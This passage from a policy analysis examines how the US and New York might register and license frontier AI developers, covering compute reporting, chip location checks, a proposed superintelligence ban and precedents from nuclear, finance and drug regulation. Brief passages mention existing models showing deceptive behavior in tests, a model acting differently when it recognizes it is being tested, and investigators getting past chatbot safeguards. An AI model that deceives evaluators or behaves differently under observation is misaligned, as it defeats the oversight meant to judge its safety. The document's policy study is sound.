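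The required list doesn't include data centers, chips or training runs. DIGIT might be able to add them, because the statute lets it decide what information the form must contain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. Other reports will fill some of the gaps, since developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, so the office won't have to rely only on its own small staff.

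A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file, which makes the law a little like a license. But the section gives DIGIT no power to reject a complete and truthful statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is also small. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to register. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation when a developer fails to submit a required document. That might include the disclosure statement, though no court has decided this.

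As of early December 2026, the state doesn't appear to have announced which developers have filed. It doesn't have to publish a list of registered developers until January 1, so the lack of a list doesn't mean that companies are refusing to register.

A state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against a company that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The RAISE Act doesn't give a formula for dividing the program's costs. Its daily penalty covers anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but the definitions in the text published by the New York State Senate don't include that term. The attorney general created an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Ten days later, the unit was still hiring lawyers, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s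 New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

New York will soon know which large companies admit to being covered, but it will have few independent ways to find the others or check companies' computing figures.

### Finding developers through their computing power

Data center operators could supply some of that evidence. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which also covered model developers, anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster would have to report its location and total capacity to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports. President Trump has since rescinded the order, and no general federal duty to report clusters appears to have replaced it.

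The Biden threshold was also too high to cover every cluster capable of a 10^26 run. It applied to clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second in theory, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could handle such a run, but its theoretical capacity is only about 3 × 10^19, so its operator would not have had to report it. The developer would have had to report the run, but officials would have had no report from the operator to check it against. A threshold of 10^19 would have covered the cluster.

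Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could check who their largest customers are, much as banks do. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for foreign cloud customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting US servers. The department's January 2024 draft would require US providers to verify these customers' identities and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office, and it apparently remains a proposal.

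Even if finalized, the rule would leave large gaps. The draft covered only foreign customers, and a foreign developer could avoid it by renting through a US front company. A cloud rule also wouldn't cover developers that own their data centers. Providers can usually see how many chips a customer has connected and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer is computing. A customer who rented from several providers could look ordinary to each of them.

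Chip location verification could help officials track hardware after it changes owners or crosses a border. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal has to go there and back. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. With several servers in different places, officials could often confirm which country a chip is in.

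The US federal government has shown interest in location checks for chips but hasn't required them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring them, and the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require them for advanced chips that need an export license. The act doesn't appear to have become law. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built tracking software that customers could choose to install.

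Location checks show where a chip is but not who is using it or what for, and they do nothing about remote access. An owner could also disconnect a chip to stop it replying, although officials could visit if it stopped replying for long. The checks would not cover older chips that lack the necessary security features. For domestic licensing, the simplest use is probably to confirm that the chips a developer has registered at a site are there.

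### Training spread over many sites

A developer can avoid a threshold for individual sites by dividing its work among several of them. If officials set the threshold at 10^19 operations a second, a developer with 30,000 H100 chips could place 7,500 at each of four sites, and every site would fall below it.

Splitting a training run across sites is technically harder than using one site, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model. Ordinary training methods need very fast connections for this, and a large new link between data centers would attract attention. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips share updates only occasionally. In their experiments with eight groups, it matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication.

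These experiments used small models. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using machines on three continents. A common estimate of training compute multiplies parameters by tokens by six, which gives about 6 × 10^22 operations, around 1,700 times less than 10^26. Later runs have probably been larger, but building a frontier model this way in secret would be a much bigger project.

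Developers already commonly split a training run across sites, as Google said in 2023 it had done with its largest Gemini model. A register should therefore count computing by developer as well as by site, and require the developer to report the whole run wherever the chips are. Officials could then add up the reports from sites and cloud providers and compare the total with the developer's own figure. A developer could still hide a run by dividing it among operators that each stay below the reporting threshold, so the threshold for sites has to be well below the level that requires a license.

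### Privacy and secrecy objections

A full register would be a valuable target for spies and thieves, who could use it to find out where each company keeps its best model, how many chips it has and whom to impersonate in a phone call. New York reduces part of this risk by leaving the contacts off its public list and exempting incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests. DIGIT must also limit access to the summaries, though it can share them with other agencies. These rules limit disclosure but don't prevent hacking, so collecting less information is the better protection. For instance, an agency could record that a developer stores weights securely and leave the details at the company for inspectors to read.

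Developers also worry that their filings could help competitors. A filing on a planned training run can reveal when a new model is coming and how much the company is spending on it, and an official who reads it might later work for a rival. An agency could ask for a broad range for the run's size beforehand and collect the exact figure only after the run ends. It would lose little, since it mainly needs to know in advance whether the run will cross the licensing threshold. For published documents, New York lets developers remove trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions where they can and keep the full version for five years.

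Cloud checks raise a different conflict, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to AI companies while building their own models. A smaller developer may not want to describe its plans to a competitor. The law could let customers send those plans directly to the agency. The provider would then only have to confirm their identity and report how much computing they used. The law could also exempt small customers. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so even a limit at that level would exempt nearly every student, researcher and ordinary business.

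Critics of chip tracking object that any remote check might become a way to spy on a chip's owner or shut the chip down. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued against building them. A location check can be much narrower than a shutdown switch, since it needs only a signature and a time, not the customer's data. But customers would have to trust that the software did nothing else, and a flaw in it could affect many chips at once. Letting outside experts inspect the code would ease some of that concern, though perhaps not enough for foreign buyers who already distrust the US government.

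## Pauses, provisional licenses and exemptions for developers already at work

A company on the register will usually have one model on the market and another in training. When a licensing law takes effect, none of this work has a license, and the agency may be months away from granting its first one. The legislature has to decide what these companies can do in the meantime. It can make them stop until they have a license, let them continue under a provisional license while the agency reviews their applications, or exempt work they have already begun, which lawyers call grandfathering.

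| | Stop until licensed | Continue under a provisional license | Continue exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Covered work stops, but only where the law applies | Existing risks continue, under conditions the agency can enforce | Existing risks continue, possibly for years |
| Competition | Foreign developers and those below the threshold gain | Existing developers gain over newcomers, who can't start without a license | Existing developers gain the most |
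| Litigation | Probably immediate, from companies that have to stop | Probably later, from companies that the agency refuses | From newcomers who object to unequal treatment, and from exempt companies when the exemption ends |
| Agency's workload | Every application is urgent | Many applications arrive together, but work continues during the review | Light at first, with the hard reviews postponed |

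Developers will also react before the law takes effect. If it exempts models already in training, every developer has a reason to start a run before the cutoff. Congress could discourage this by setting a cutoff that has already passed, such as the day the bill was introduced. If the law imposes a pause, developers have a reason to finish their runs early or publish model weights. Congress has no similar remedy for published weights, because no later order can undo their release.

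### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent US proposal for stopping development first is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026, and introduced on September 23 (H.R. 10538 in the House). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on less capable "advanced" systems.

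The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between those two dates. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only matched human performance on many tasks would have met the first definition but might not meet the second. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity.

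The pause would cover far more of what companies do now. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary could adjust the threshold as the technology advanced. The secretary would probably need that power soon, because the starting threshold, which matches the EU's, already excludes some strong recent models.

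After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. For each model, it would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The secretary would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including their data centers. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

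Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors might not have to prove that an executive intended to break the law. Individual employees could also face ten-year bans from the industry, according to Wilkins. A company could lose its authorization, along with intellectual property and other assets connected to the violation. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

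It is less clear what would happen to models already on sale. Tom's Guide reports that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But according to Roll Call, it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Developers have already reported deceptive behavior in tests of existing models, so a strict secretary might be able to apply the ban to current products.

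The condition for ending the pause is also vague. The sponsors' one-page summary sets no deadline and names no official to decide when the department is ready. A secretary could prolong the pause by citing unfilled jobs, or end it early by issuing thin rules and declaring the department fully staffed. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies. An AI department would start with far fewer experienced staff.

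In March, Sanders had introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centers until Congress enacted AI safeguards. The executive branch, rather than Congress, would largely control when the pause in the September bill ended.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the September bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Wilkins reported in November that it was gaining support after the Democrats' election victory, though moderate Democrats might not back it. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

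### The arguments over stopping first

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar argue that developers have shown they can't control their existing systems, so they shouldn't build more powerful ones. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach involving more than 1,000 of its agents. It also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to honor them. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer.

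Another argument for a pause is that it changes who loses when an agency is slow. If developers can keep working during the review, delay hurts them little and the public bears the risk. If they have to stop, they have a strong reason to want the agency adequately funded and staffed. But they would have just as strong a reason to press for weak standards and quick approvals, so the agency would need enough independence to resist them.

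The strongest practical objection is that developers in other countries wouldn't have to stop. President Trump describes AI as a race with China that the United States is winning. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and use export controls, but the pause would start before any agreement was in place.

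Epoch estimates that the best open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A one-year pause could therefore let Chinese developers catch up and pull ahead, unless their progress depends heavily on distilling US models. The effect on safety is also uncertain, since a pause could reduce the pressure on everyone to hurry or shift the most advanced development to countries with weaker oversight.

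Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article, takes the dangers seriously but doubts that the federal government could run such a complicated regulator well. It also warns that officials could approve or block systems for political ends. That concern is understandable given the administration's private dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in June, although published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce it. Other critics object to the new department itself. Forkast reports that in early September all G20 members endorsed principles advising against new regulators specifically for AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for confronting superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach".

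A pause would also delay useful products and leave expensive equipment underused. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, 30,000 chips cost about $44 million a month. A developer could use some of them to run existing models for customers, so it wouldn't lose the full amount. A smaller company with no product to sell would suffer more, because it would have to keep paying for staff and chips without revenue.

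Companies might sue, claiming that the pause took their property without compensation. The closest precedent is probably *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), about landowners near Lake Tahoe who could not build for 32 months while officials prepared a development plan. The Supreme Court held that a temporary moratorium isn't automatically a taking and that courts must weigh the circumstances of each case, but it added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers own chips and software instead of land. Still, a pause with a definite end date would probably be easier to defend than an open-ended one.

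### Nuclear power and the Atomic Energy Acts

The United States began civilian nuclear regulation with an even stricter pause. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the facilities for producing it. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the wartime bomb project on January 1, 1947. Private companies ran many of its plants under contract, but they couldn't build nuclear power businesses of their own.

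Congress relaxed the monopoly eight years later with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and own reactors if the commission licensed them. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The commission issued its first construction permits for large private power plants in May 1956, about 20 months after the act. It already employed many of the country's nuclear experts, and no company needed permission to keep running an existing reactor.

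An AI agency would have neither advantage. The leading developers are private, most of the experts work for them, and millions of people already use their products. Congress can't recreate the conditions of 1946 by pausing development, because the companies would keep their models, data and staff. Nationalizing the developers would come closer, but it would be a much larger step than licensing them.

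The monopoly also did little to slow a determined foreign rival. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after the 1946 act, though its spies had obtained many of the important secrets during the war, before the act could protect them. Congress opened civilian nuclear power to private companies in 1954, partly to keep up with other countries.

Temporary permission can also weaken a later review. In 1956 the commission let a group of companies start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, even though its own advisory committee thought there was too little evidence that the reactor would be safe. Labor unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could wait to make its final safety finding until the companies applied to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that by then, with millions of dollars invested, the momentum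 would favor the applicant. The commission allowed the reactor to operate, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, injuring no one. An AI agency would face similar pressure if it let a developer finish an expensive training run before deciding whether the model was safe enough to use.

### Provisional permission in British finance

British financial regulators have twice let existing firms continue while they applied for permission. In April 2014, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over regulating consumer credit from the Office of Fair Trading, which was closing. Nearly 50,000 firms, from payday lenders to car dealers that arranged loans, registered for "interim permission" by March 31. A firm with a license from the old regulator could get it by completing a short form and paying a fee. Firms without interim permission had to stop until the FCA authorized them.

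The FCA gave each of these firms a period in which to apply for full permission, and staggered the periods from October 2014 to March 2016. If all 50,000 had applied, the FCA would have received an average of about 2,800 applications a month. A firm that missed its period lost its interim permission.

The FCA could also act against firms before it had reviewed their applications. Wonga, then Britain's best-known payday lender, held only interim permission when it agreed with the FCA in October 2014 to write off the debts of about 330,000 customers. It had lent money to many people who couldn't afford to repay it. A provisional license can protect the public during the review if it comes with rules and the agency has the power to enforce them.

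The FCA later had much more trouble with cryptoasset firms. In January 2020 it began checking whether these firms had adequate controls against money laundering. Existing firms had a year to register, but the FCA couldn't finish its reviews in time. In December 2020 it created a temporary register that let firms that had already applied keep trading until July 2021. Existing firms that hadn't applied by mid-December had to stop trading by January 10, 2021. The FCA later extended the temporary register to the end of March 2022, and let about a dozen firms stay on it after that.

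By January 2023 the FCA had reported these results for all cryptoasset applications since 2020, including those from new firms:

| Result | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 41 | 15% |
| Refused or withdrawn | 195 | 74% |
| Rejected as incomplete | 29 | 11% |

These figures don't separate refusals from withdrawals. Applicants often withdraw when they expect a refusal, to avoid a formal decision against them. So a regulator can turn away most of the firms in an industry while formally refusing only a few. Some of the firms that withdrew may have been safe but unable to afford the process, and some moved abroad and kept serving British customers.

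The FCA let weak firms trade for more than a year before deciding that they didn't meet its standards, which is the main drawback of provisional permission. The consumer credit firms had held licenses before, but most cryptoasset firms were facing their first real review, as AI developers would be. An AI agency should therefore expect some early applications to fail, and Congress should decide in advance what happens to a developer's models if its application is rejected.

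US law could make provisional licenses last longer than Congress intends. Under section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, if a license holder applies on time for a renewal or a new license, its existing license for a continuing activity doesn't expire until the agency makes a final decision. If a court applied this rule to provisional AI licenses, developers could keep operating for as long as the agency took to decide. Congress could prevent this by stating when a provisional license ends, even if an application is still pending. But a firm end date could shut down a qualified developer because the agency was slow, so the law would also need a deadline for the agency's decisions. The provisional certificates for pathogen laboratories avoided part of this problem because laboratories had to submit complete applications before the application deadline.

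### Drugs approved before 1962

Exemptions take pressure off a new regulator, but they can leave bad products on the market for decades. Until October 1962, a US drug company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. Congress then also required evidence that drugs worked. After a two-year grace period, the new rule applied to drugs the FDA had approved since 1938, but the agency let them stay on sale until it could review them.

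The FDA didn't have enough experts for so many reviews. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences for help, and panels of outside scientists evaluated the drugs over the next few years. The FDA then had to turn the panels' findings into legal decisions about each product, and some manufacturers fought those decisions. The drug company Upjohn, for example, went to court to keep selling Panalba, whose combination of two antibiotics the panels had judged ineffective, but it lost in 1970.

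Public health groups sued over the delays, and in 1972 a federal judge ordered the FDA to follow a timetable of about four years. The agency missed it. By the FDA's count in 1984, 22 years after the law, 2,225 of 3,443 products were effective, 1,051 were not, and 167 were still waiting for a final decision. Patients had been able to buy many of the products that failed, almost a third of the total, for years after the new test became law.

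These drugs had passed a safety review, whereas exempt AI models would have had no mandatory check. AI models usually go out of date faster than drugs, which might make the exemption less harmful, since customers would soon move to newer models that needed approval. But a developer could keep improving an exempt model to avoid applying for a license, and an open-weight model would remain available in any case. The EU's AI Act gives older general-purpose models extra time to comply, a milder exemption because it ends on a fixed date.

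A sensible exemption would have a similar end date and would no longer cover a model after a major change. An agency could define a major change partly by the amount of additional computing, but it would also need to look at new capabilities, because fine-tuning can add them with little computing.

### How long a backlog lasts

The time an agency needs to clear its backlog depends on how many more applications it decides than it receives. If B applications are waiting, the agency decides m a month and a new ones arrive each month, the backlog shrinks by m − a each month. The time to clear it is:

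T = B / (m − a)

In this invented example, 60 applications are waiting and 4 more arrive each month.

| Decisions a month (m) | Monthly change in backlog | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Grows by 1 | Never; 72 are waiting after a year |
| 4 | No change | Never; 60 are always waiting |
| 5 | Falls by 1 | 60 months |
| 6 | Falls by 2 | 30 months |
| 10 | Falls by 6 | 10 months |

When monthly decisions (m) only slightly exceed monthly applications (a), a small increase in capacity can greatly shorten the time needed to clear the backlog. Going from five decisions a month to six halves the time, from five years to two and a half. When m equals a, the agency eventually decides every application, but the backlog never shrinks. When m is less than a, the backlog grows until the agency hires more reviewers, simplifies its reviews or receives fewer applications.

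The number of decisions an agency can make depends on its staff. If a review takes a team of four people two months, an agency that wants to make six decisions a month would need 12 teams, or 48 people. Ten decisions a month would take 80. These figures are also invented, but 48 reviewers might be more than CAISSI's current staff. The agency would need most of them before applications arrived, since a reviewer hired a year later would face a much longer queue.

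How long each developer waits depends on the order of review, which the formula doesn't set. In the case with six decisions a month, the agency could review applications strictly in order and finish the original 60 in ten months, with new applicants waiting behind them. If it reviewed the four newcomers each month first, it would have time for only two of the original applications, and the last of the existing developers would keep its provisional license for 30 months. Reviewing in order is safer if existing developers have the riskiest models, but putting newcomers first is fairer to them, since they can't start work without a license while their established competitors are selling products.

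Real backlogs rarely follow the formula exactly, because m and a change over time. The FBI's backlog of pathogen checks fell by an average of about 490 applications a month between November 2003 and June 2004, after the bureau fixed its early processing problems. The FDA's drug review had a mostly closed list, so a was close to zero, but the agency still averaged only about 12 final decisions a month over 22 years. Withdrawals also reduce a backlog, which is one reason the number of cleared applications is a poor measure of review quality.

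### Different rules for different activities

Congress can set different rules for different things a developer does. A hosted service could continue under a provisional license, because the agency could still shut it down. Developers could have to wait for full approval before starting very large training runs or releasing model weights. Older models with well-understood capabilities could get a temporary exemption, which would let reviewers spend their time on the newest ones.

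The provisional license should be easy to get but carry conditions from the first day. The agency could require a developer to register, report serious incidents, meet basic security standards and let government testers examine its models. These conditions are simple enough to enforce before the agency finishes its full standards. The license would lapse if the developer missed its application deadline or gave false information.

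Training runs already under way are harder to deal with. Stopping one immediately could waste millions of dollars, but letting it finish could create the momentum that Justice Douglas described. Regulators could compromise by letting the run continue while requiring tests at set points and barring any release or wider internal use without permission. The developer would know from the start that it might not be able to use the result, and could decide whether to keep spending.

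This arrangement would still allow some dangerous progress. Developers can improve an existing model with better tools or more computing time per answer, and they could use it internally to speed up their research. The provisional license would therefore have to cover major upgrades and internal use as well as public services. Inspectors would need access to company records to check the upgrades and internal use.

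## Setting standards and reviewing the first applications

A developer with a provisional license will eventually have to file a full application, and it can't prepare one until the agency explains what the application must contain. The agency also needs a procedure for deciding each application. Private auditors will probably do much of the testing, and the government has to decide which auditors are competent before it can require developers to hire them.

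### What an applicant would have to show

An application would probably need four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the developer would submit | How mature it is in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act for long periods unsupervised | Many tests exist, but the best models outgrow them and few have an agreed pass mark |
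| Security of the weights | Who can reach the weights, and what happened when hired experts tried to steal them | Fairly mature, except against foreign intelligence services |
| Internal use | Which unreleased models the company runs, what they can access and who monitors them | The least developed |
| Incident plans | How the company would detect a problem, shut a model down and tell the authorities | Easy to write and rehearse, with little proof that the plans work |

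Other governments have the same gaps. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists pre-release safety evidence, independent verification, controls on internal deployment and a definition of acceptable risk among the things British regulation lacks. Without a definition of acceptable risk, a reviewer can't tell from a test result whether the model passed.

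Capability tests have the further problem that they stop working as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has a model attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon, h, is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In simplified form, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

p = 1 / (1 + t / h)

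Suppose the set's longest tasks take 16 hours, and there are 15 of them. A model with a horizon of 32 hours would complete about 10 (two thirds), and a model with a horizon of 64 hours would complete about 12 (four fifths). Luck could easily produce or hide a gap of two tasks, so the test can't reliably tell the models apart, even though one can handle tasks twice as long. These numbers are invented, but METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

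An agency could still use the test to show that a model is above a limit of, say, eight hours, but not how far above. A license standard probably shouldn't name a particular test, because the test may stop being useful before the agency can amend the rule.

A reassuring result can also be wrong because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, as Anthropic reported of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in 2025. Small samples add to the uncertainty. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), government investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tried but ran too few trials for statistical significance.

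Evidence about security is easier to judge because an agency can hire people to try to break in. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a US think tank, described 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five levels of security against them. The highest level is meant to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services. The researchers thought it was not yet achievable, so an agency that required it from the start would have to refuse every applicant.

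Internal use is hard to check because the company controls the logs that hold most of the evidence. There is also no agreed limit on what an unreleased model may do inside the company that built it. In a first application, regulators could ask for facts instead of proof of safety. For example, experts advising California's governor want developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

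The same experts want large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. A drill is better evidence than a written plan, but it should test detection as well as shutdown, because a shutdown procedure doesn't help a company that hasn't noticed anything wrong. After the July breach, OpenAI didn't notice anything wrong for days.

### Rules, guidance or conditions

The agency could put its first standards in a binding rule, in guidance, or in the conditions of individual licenses.

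A binding rule applies equally to every applicant, and courts can enforce it. But the agency usually has to put the rule through notice and comment, and has to repeat the process to change it. Technical standards can also come late, as they have in the EU, which leaves regulators without a standard for judging compliance with any duty that depends on them.

Guidance describes what the agency expects without making it compulsory. The FDA publishes a lot of it, and drug companies usually follow it because they want their products approved. An agency can issue guidance in weeks and replace it when a test stops working. But an applicant can prove safety in another way, and the agency can't refuse a license just because the applicant ignored the guidance. If officials treat guidance as compulsory, a court may decide that it is really a rule and strike it down because the agency skipped public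 comment.

The agency could also start with no general standards and work them out one license at a time. US law gives agencies a lot of room to do this, since the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that an agency may develop policy through individual decisions as well as rules. Setting standards this way is the fastest way to begin, and it lets reviewers learn from real applications. But the first applicants can't know what they have to prove, and later ones may get different terms. The conditions that Anthropic negotiated in June 2026 had both problems.

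The best first set of standards would probably combine a short binding rule, guidance, and conditions on each license. The rule would state what an applicant must prove, such as that an outsider with ordinary skills can't use the model to make a pathogen. The guidance would list the tests that the agency currently accepts as proof, and the license conditions would be specific to the model. If the agency published those conditions without the security details, the next applicant could learn from them.

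The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, divides the work somewhat similarly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could write rules on matters such as when a change to a model counts as "substantial". Starting in 2028, the director of the federal testing center would recommend each year whether to update the main definitions.

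### One application from filing to decision

Carpenter and Ezell note that the main burden of approval regulation is the experiments a company has to run before filing, not the agency's decision. Reviewers and developers should therefore agree on the tests early, ideally before training starts, so that developers don't spend months on tests the agency won't accept.

When the application arrives, staff check that it is complete. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether a new drug application is good enough to review. An AI agency should need less time, perhaps two weeks, because it would get a handful of applications and would already know the applicants from its register. An incomplete application goes back to the developer, and the review period doesn't start.

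The reviewers then read the evidence, repeat some of the tests and run a few of their own that the developer hasn't seen. They will almost certainly need more data, so the law has to specify how waiting for it affects the review deadline. Suppose the agency has 90 days, asks for another test on day 40, and gets the result on day 60. It then has 50 days left if the wait doesn't count toward the deadline, or 30 if it does.

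| What the clock does | Latest day for a decision |
|---|---|
| Keeps running | 90 |
| Pauses until the developer replies | 110 |
| Starts again when the developer replies | 150 |

If the review clock keeps running while the agency waits for information, a developer can use up the agency's time by replying slowly. If each request restarts the clock, the agency can postpone a decision indefinitely. Pausing the clock seems fairest, with a limit on how many times the agency can do it.

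At the end of the review, the agency grants the license, grants it with conditions, or refuses it and gives reasons. If the agency misses the deadline, the law has to treat the application as either approved or refused, and that choice can matter more than anything in the standards.

Under the US drug law of 1938, a new drug application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company gave up in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Americans were largely spared these harms because one reviewer was stubborn and the rules let her delay approval. Congress ended automatic approval later that year.

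The FDA still gives permission by default at an earlier stage. A company can begin testing a drug on people 30 days after submitting its plan unless the agency stops it. Those trials are small and the agency can halt them at any time, so a mistake is easier to correct.

AI licensing could follow the same logic. The regulator's silence could count as approval for an update to a hosted model, but as refusal for publishing weights or starting a very large training run. The 2024 Senate bill for a Commerce Department office instead treated silence as approval in every case. Developers left waiting need a remedy, and US law already lets a court order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed.

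Review deadlines also have to suit the speed of the industry. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after accepting the application. Open models trail closed ones by only about four months, so a closed model held for ten could be worse than the free alternatives by the time it got its license. The 30 days in the June 2026 executive order and the 90 days in the 2024 bill are more realistic, but reviewers can only meet them if they start early. Newsom's advisers want independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Reviewers would then already have most of the evidence when the developer applied.

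### US drug reviews after user fees

By the late 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug, and patients and companies blamed a shortage of staff. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies a fee for each application and yearly fees for products and factories. Congress required the FDA to spend the fees on drug review and meant them to add to the agency's ordinary budget instead of replacing it.

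The first five years of fees paid for about 600 more staff. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of applications for the most important drugs within six.

GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The fees' own contribution to this drop is less certain. Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found in 2003 that approval times fell as the FDA's staff grew, whether companies or taxpayers funded the staff. An AI agency could therefore expect similar results from an ordinary appropriation, if Congress maintained it every year.

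The evidence on whether review deadlines make drugs less safe is mixed. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.10% of those approved in 1985–1992 to 3.47% of those approved in 1993–2000. But in 2008 Carpenter and others reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, but they still found the link after correcting some errors. Reviewers facing a deadline may approve a drug they would otherwise have studied for longer. An AI agency should probably be able to extend a deadline once, with a published explanation, so that it doesn't have to rush an approval or reject an application without good reason.

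Fees also give companies some influence over the agency. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry each time. That influence might be a bigger problem in AI, where the agency would be bargaining with fewer than ten companies.

The comparison is also limited because the FDA had reviewed drugs for more than 50 years when the fees began, so new staff could learn from experienced ones and follow methods that already worked. An AI agency that hired 600 people now would have no experienced reviewers to train them.

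### China's filing system for generative AI

China built a review system for AI much faster. Its interim measures on generative AI services took effect on August 15, 2023, four months after the government published a draft. They require a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on August 31, after getting approval.

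| Date | Generative AI services on file with the national regulator |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | A first group of roughly ten |
| March 2024 | 117 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| March 2025 | 346 |

The Chinese regulator added 238 services during 2024, or about 20 a month. A US agency would need to handle far fewer, because the Chinese system covers ordinary chatbots as well as the most advanced models.

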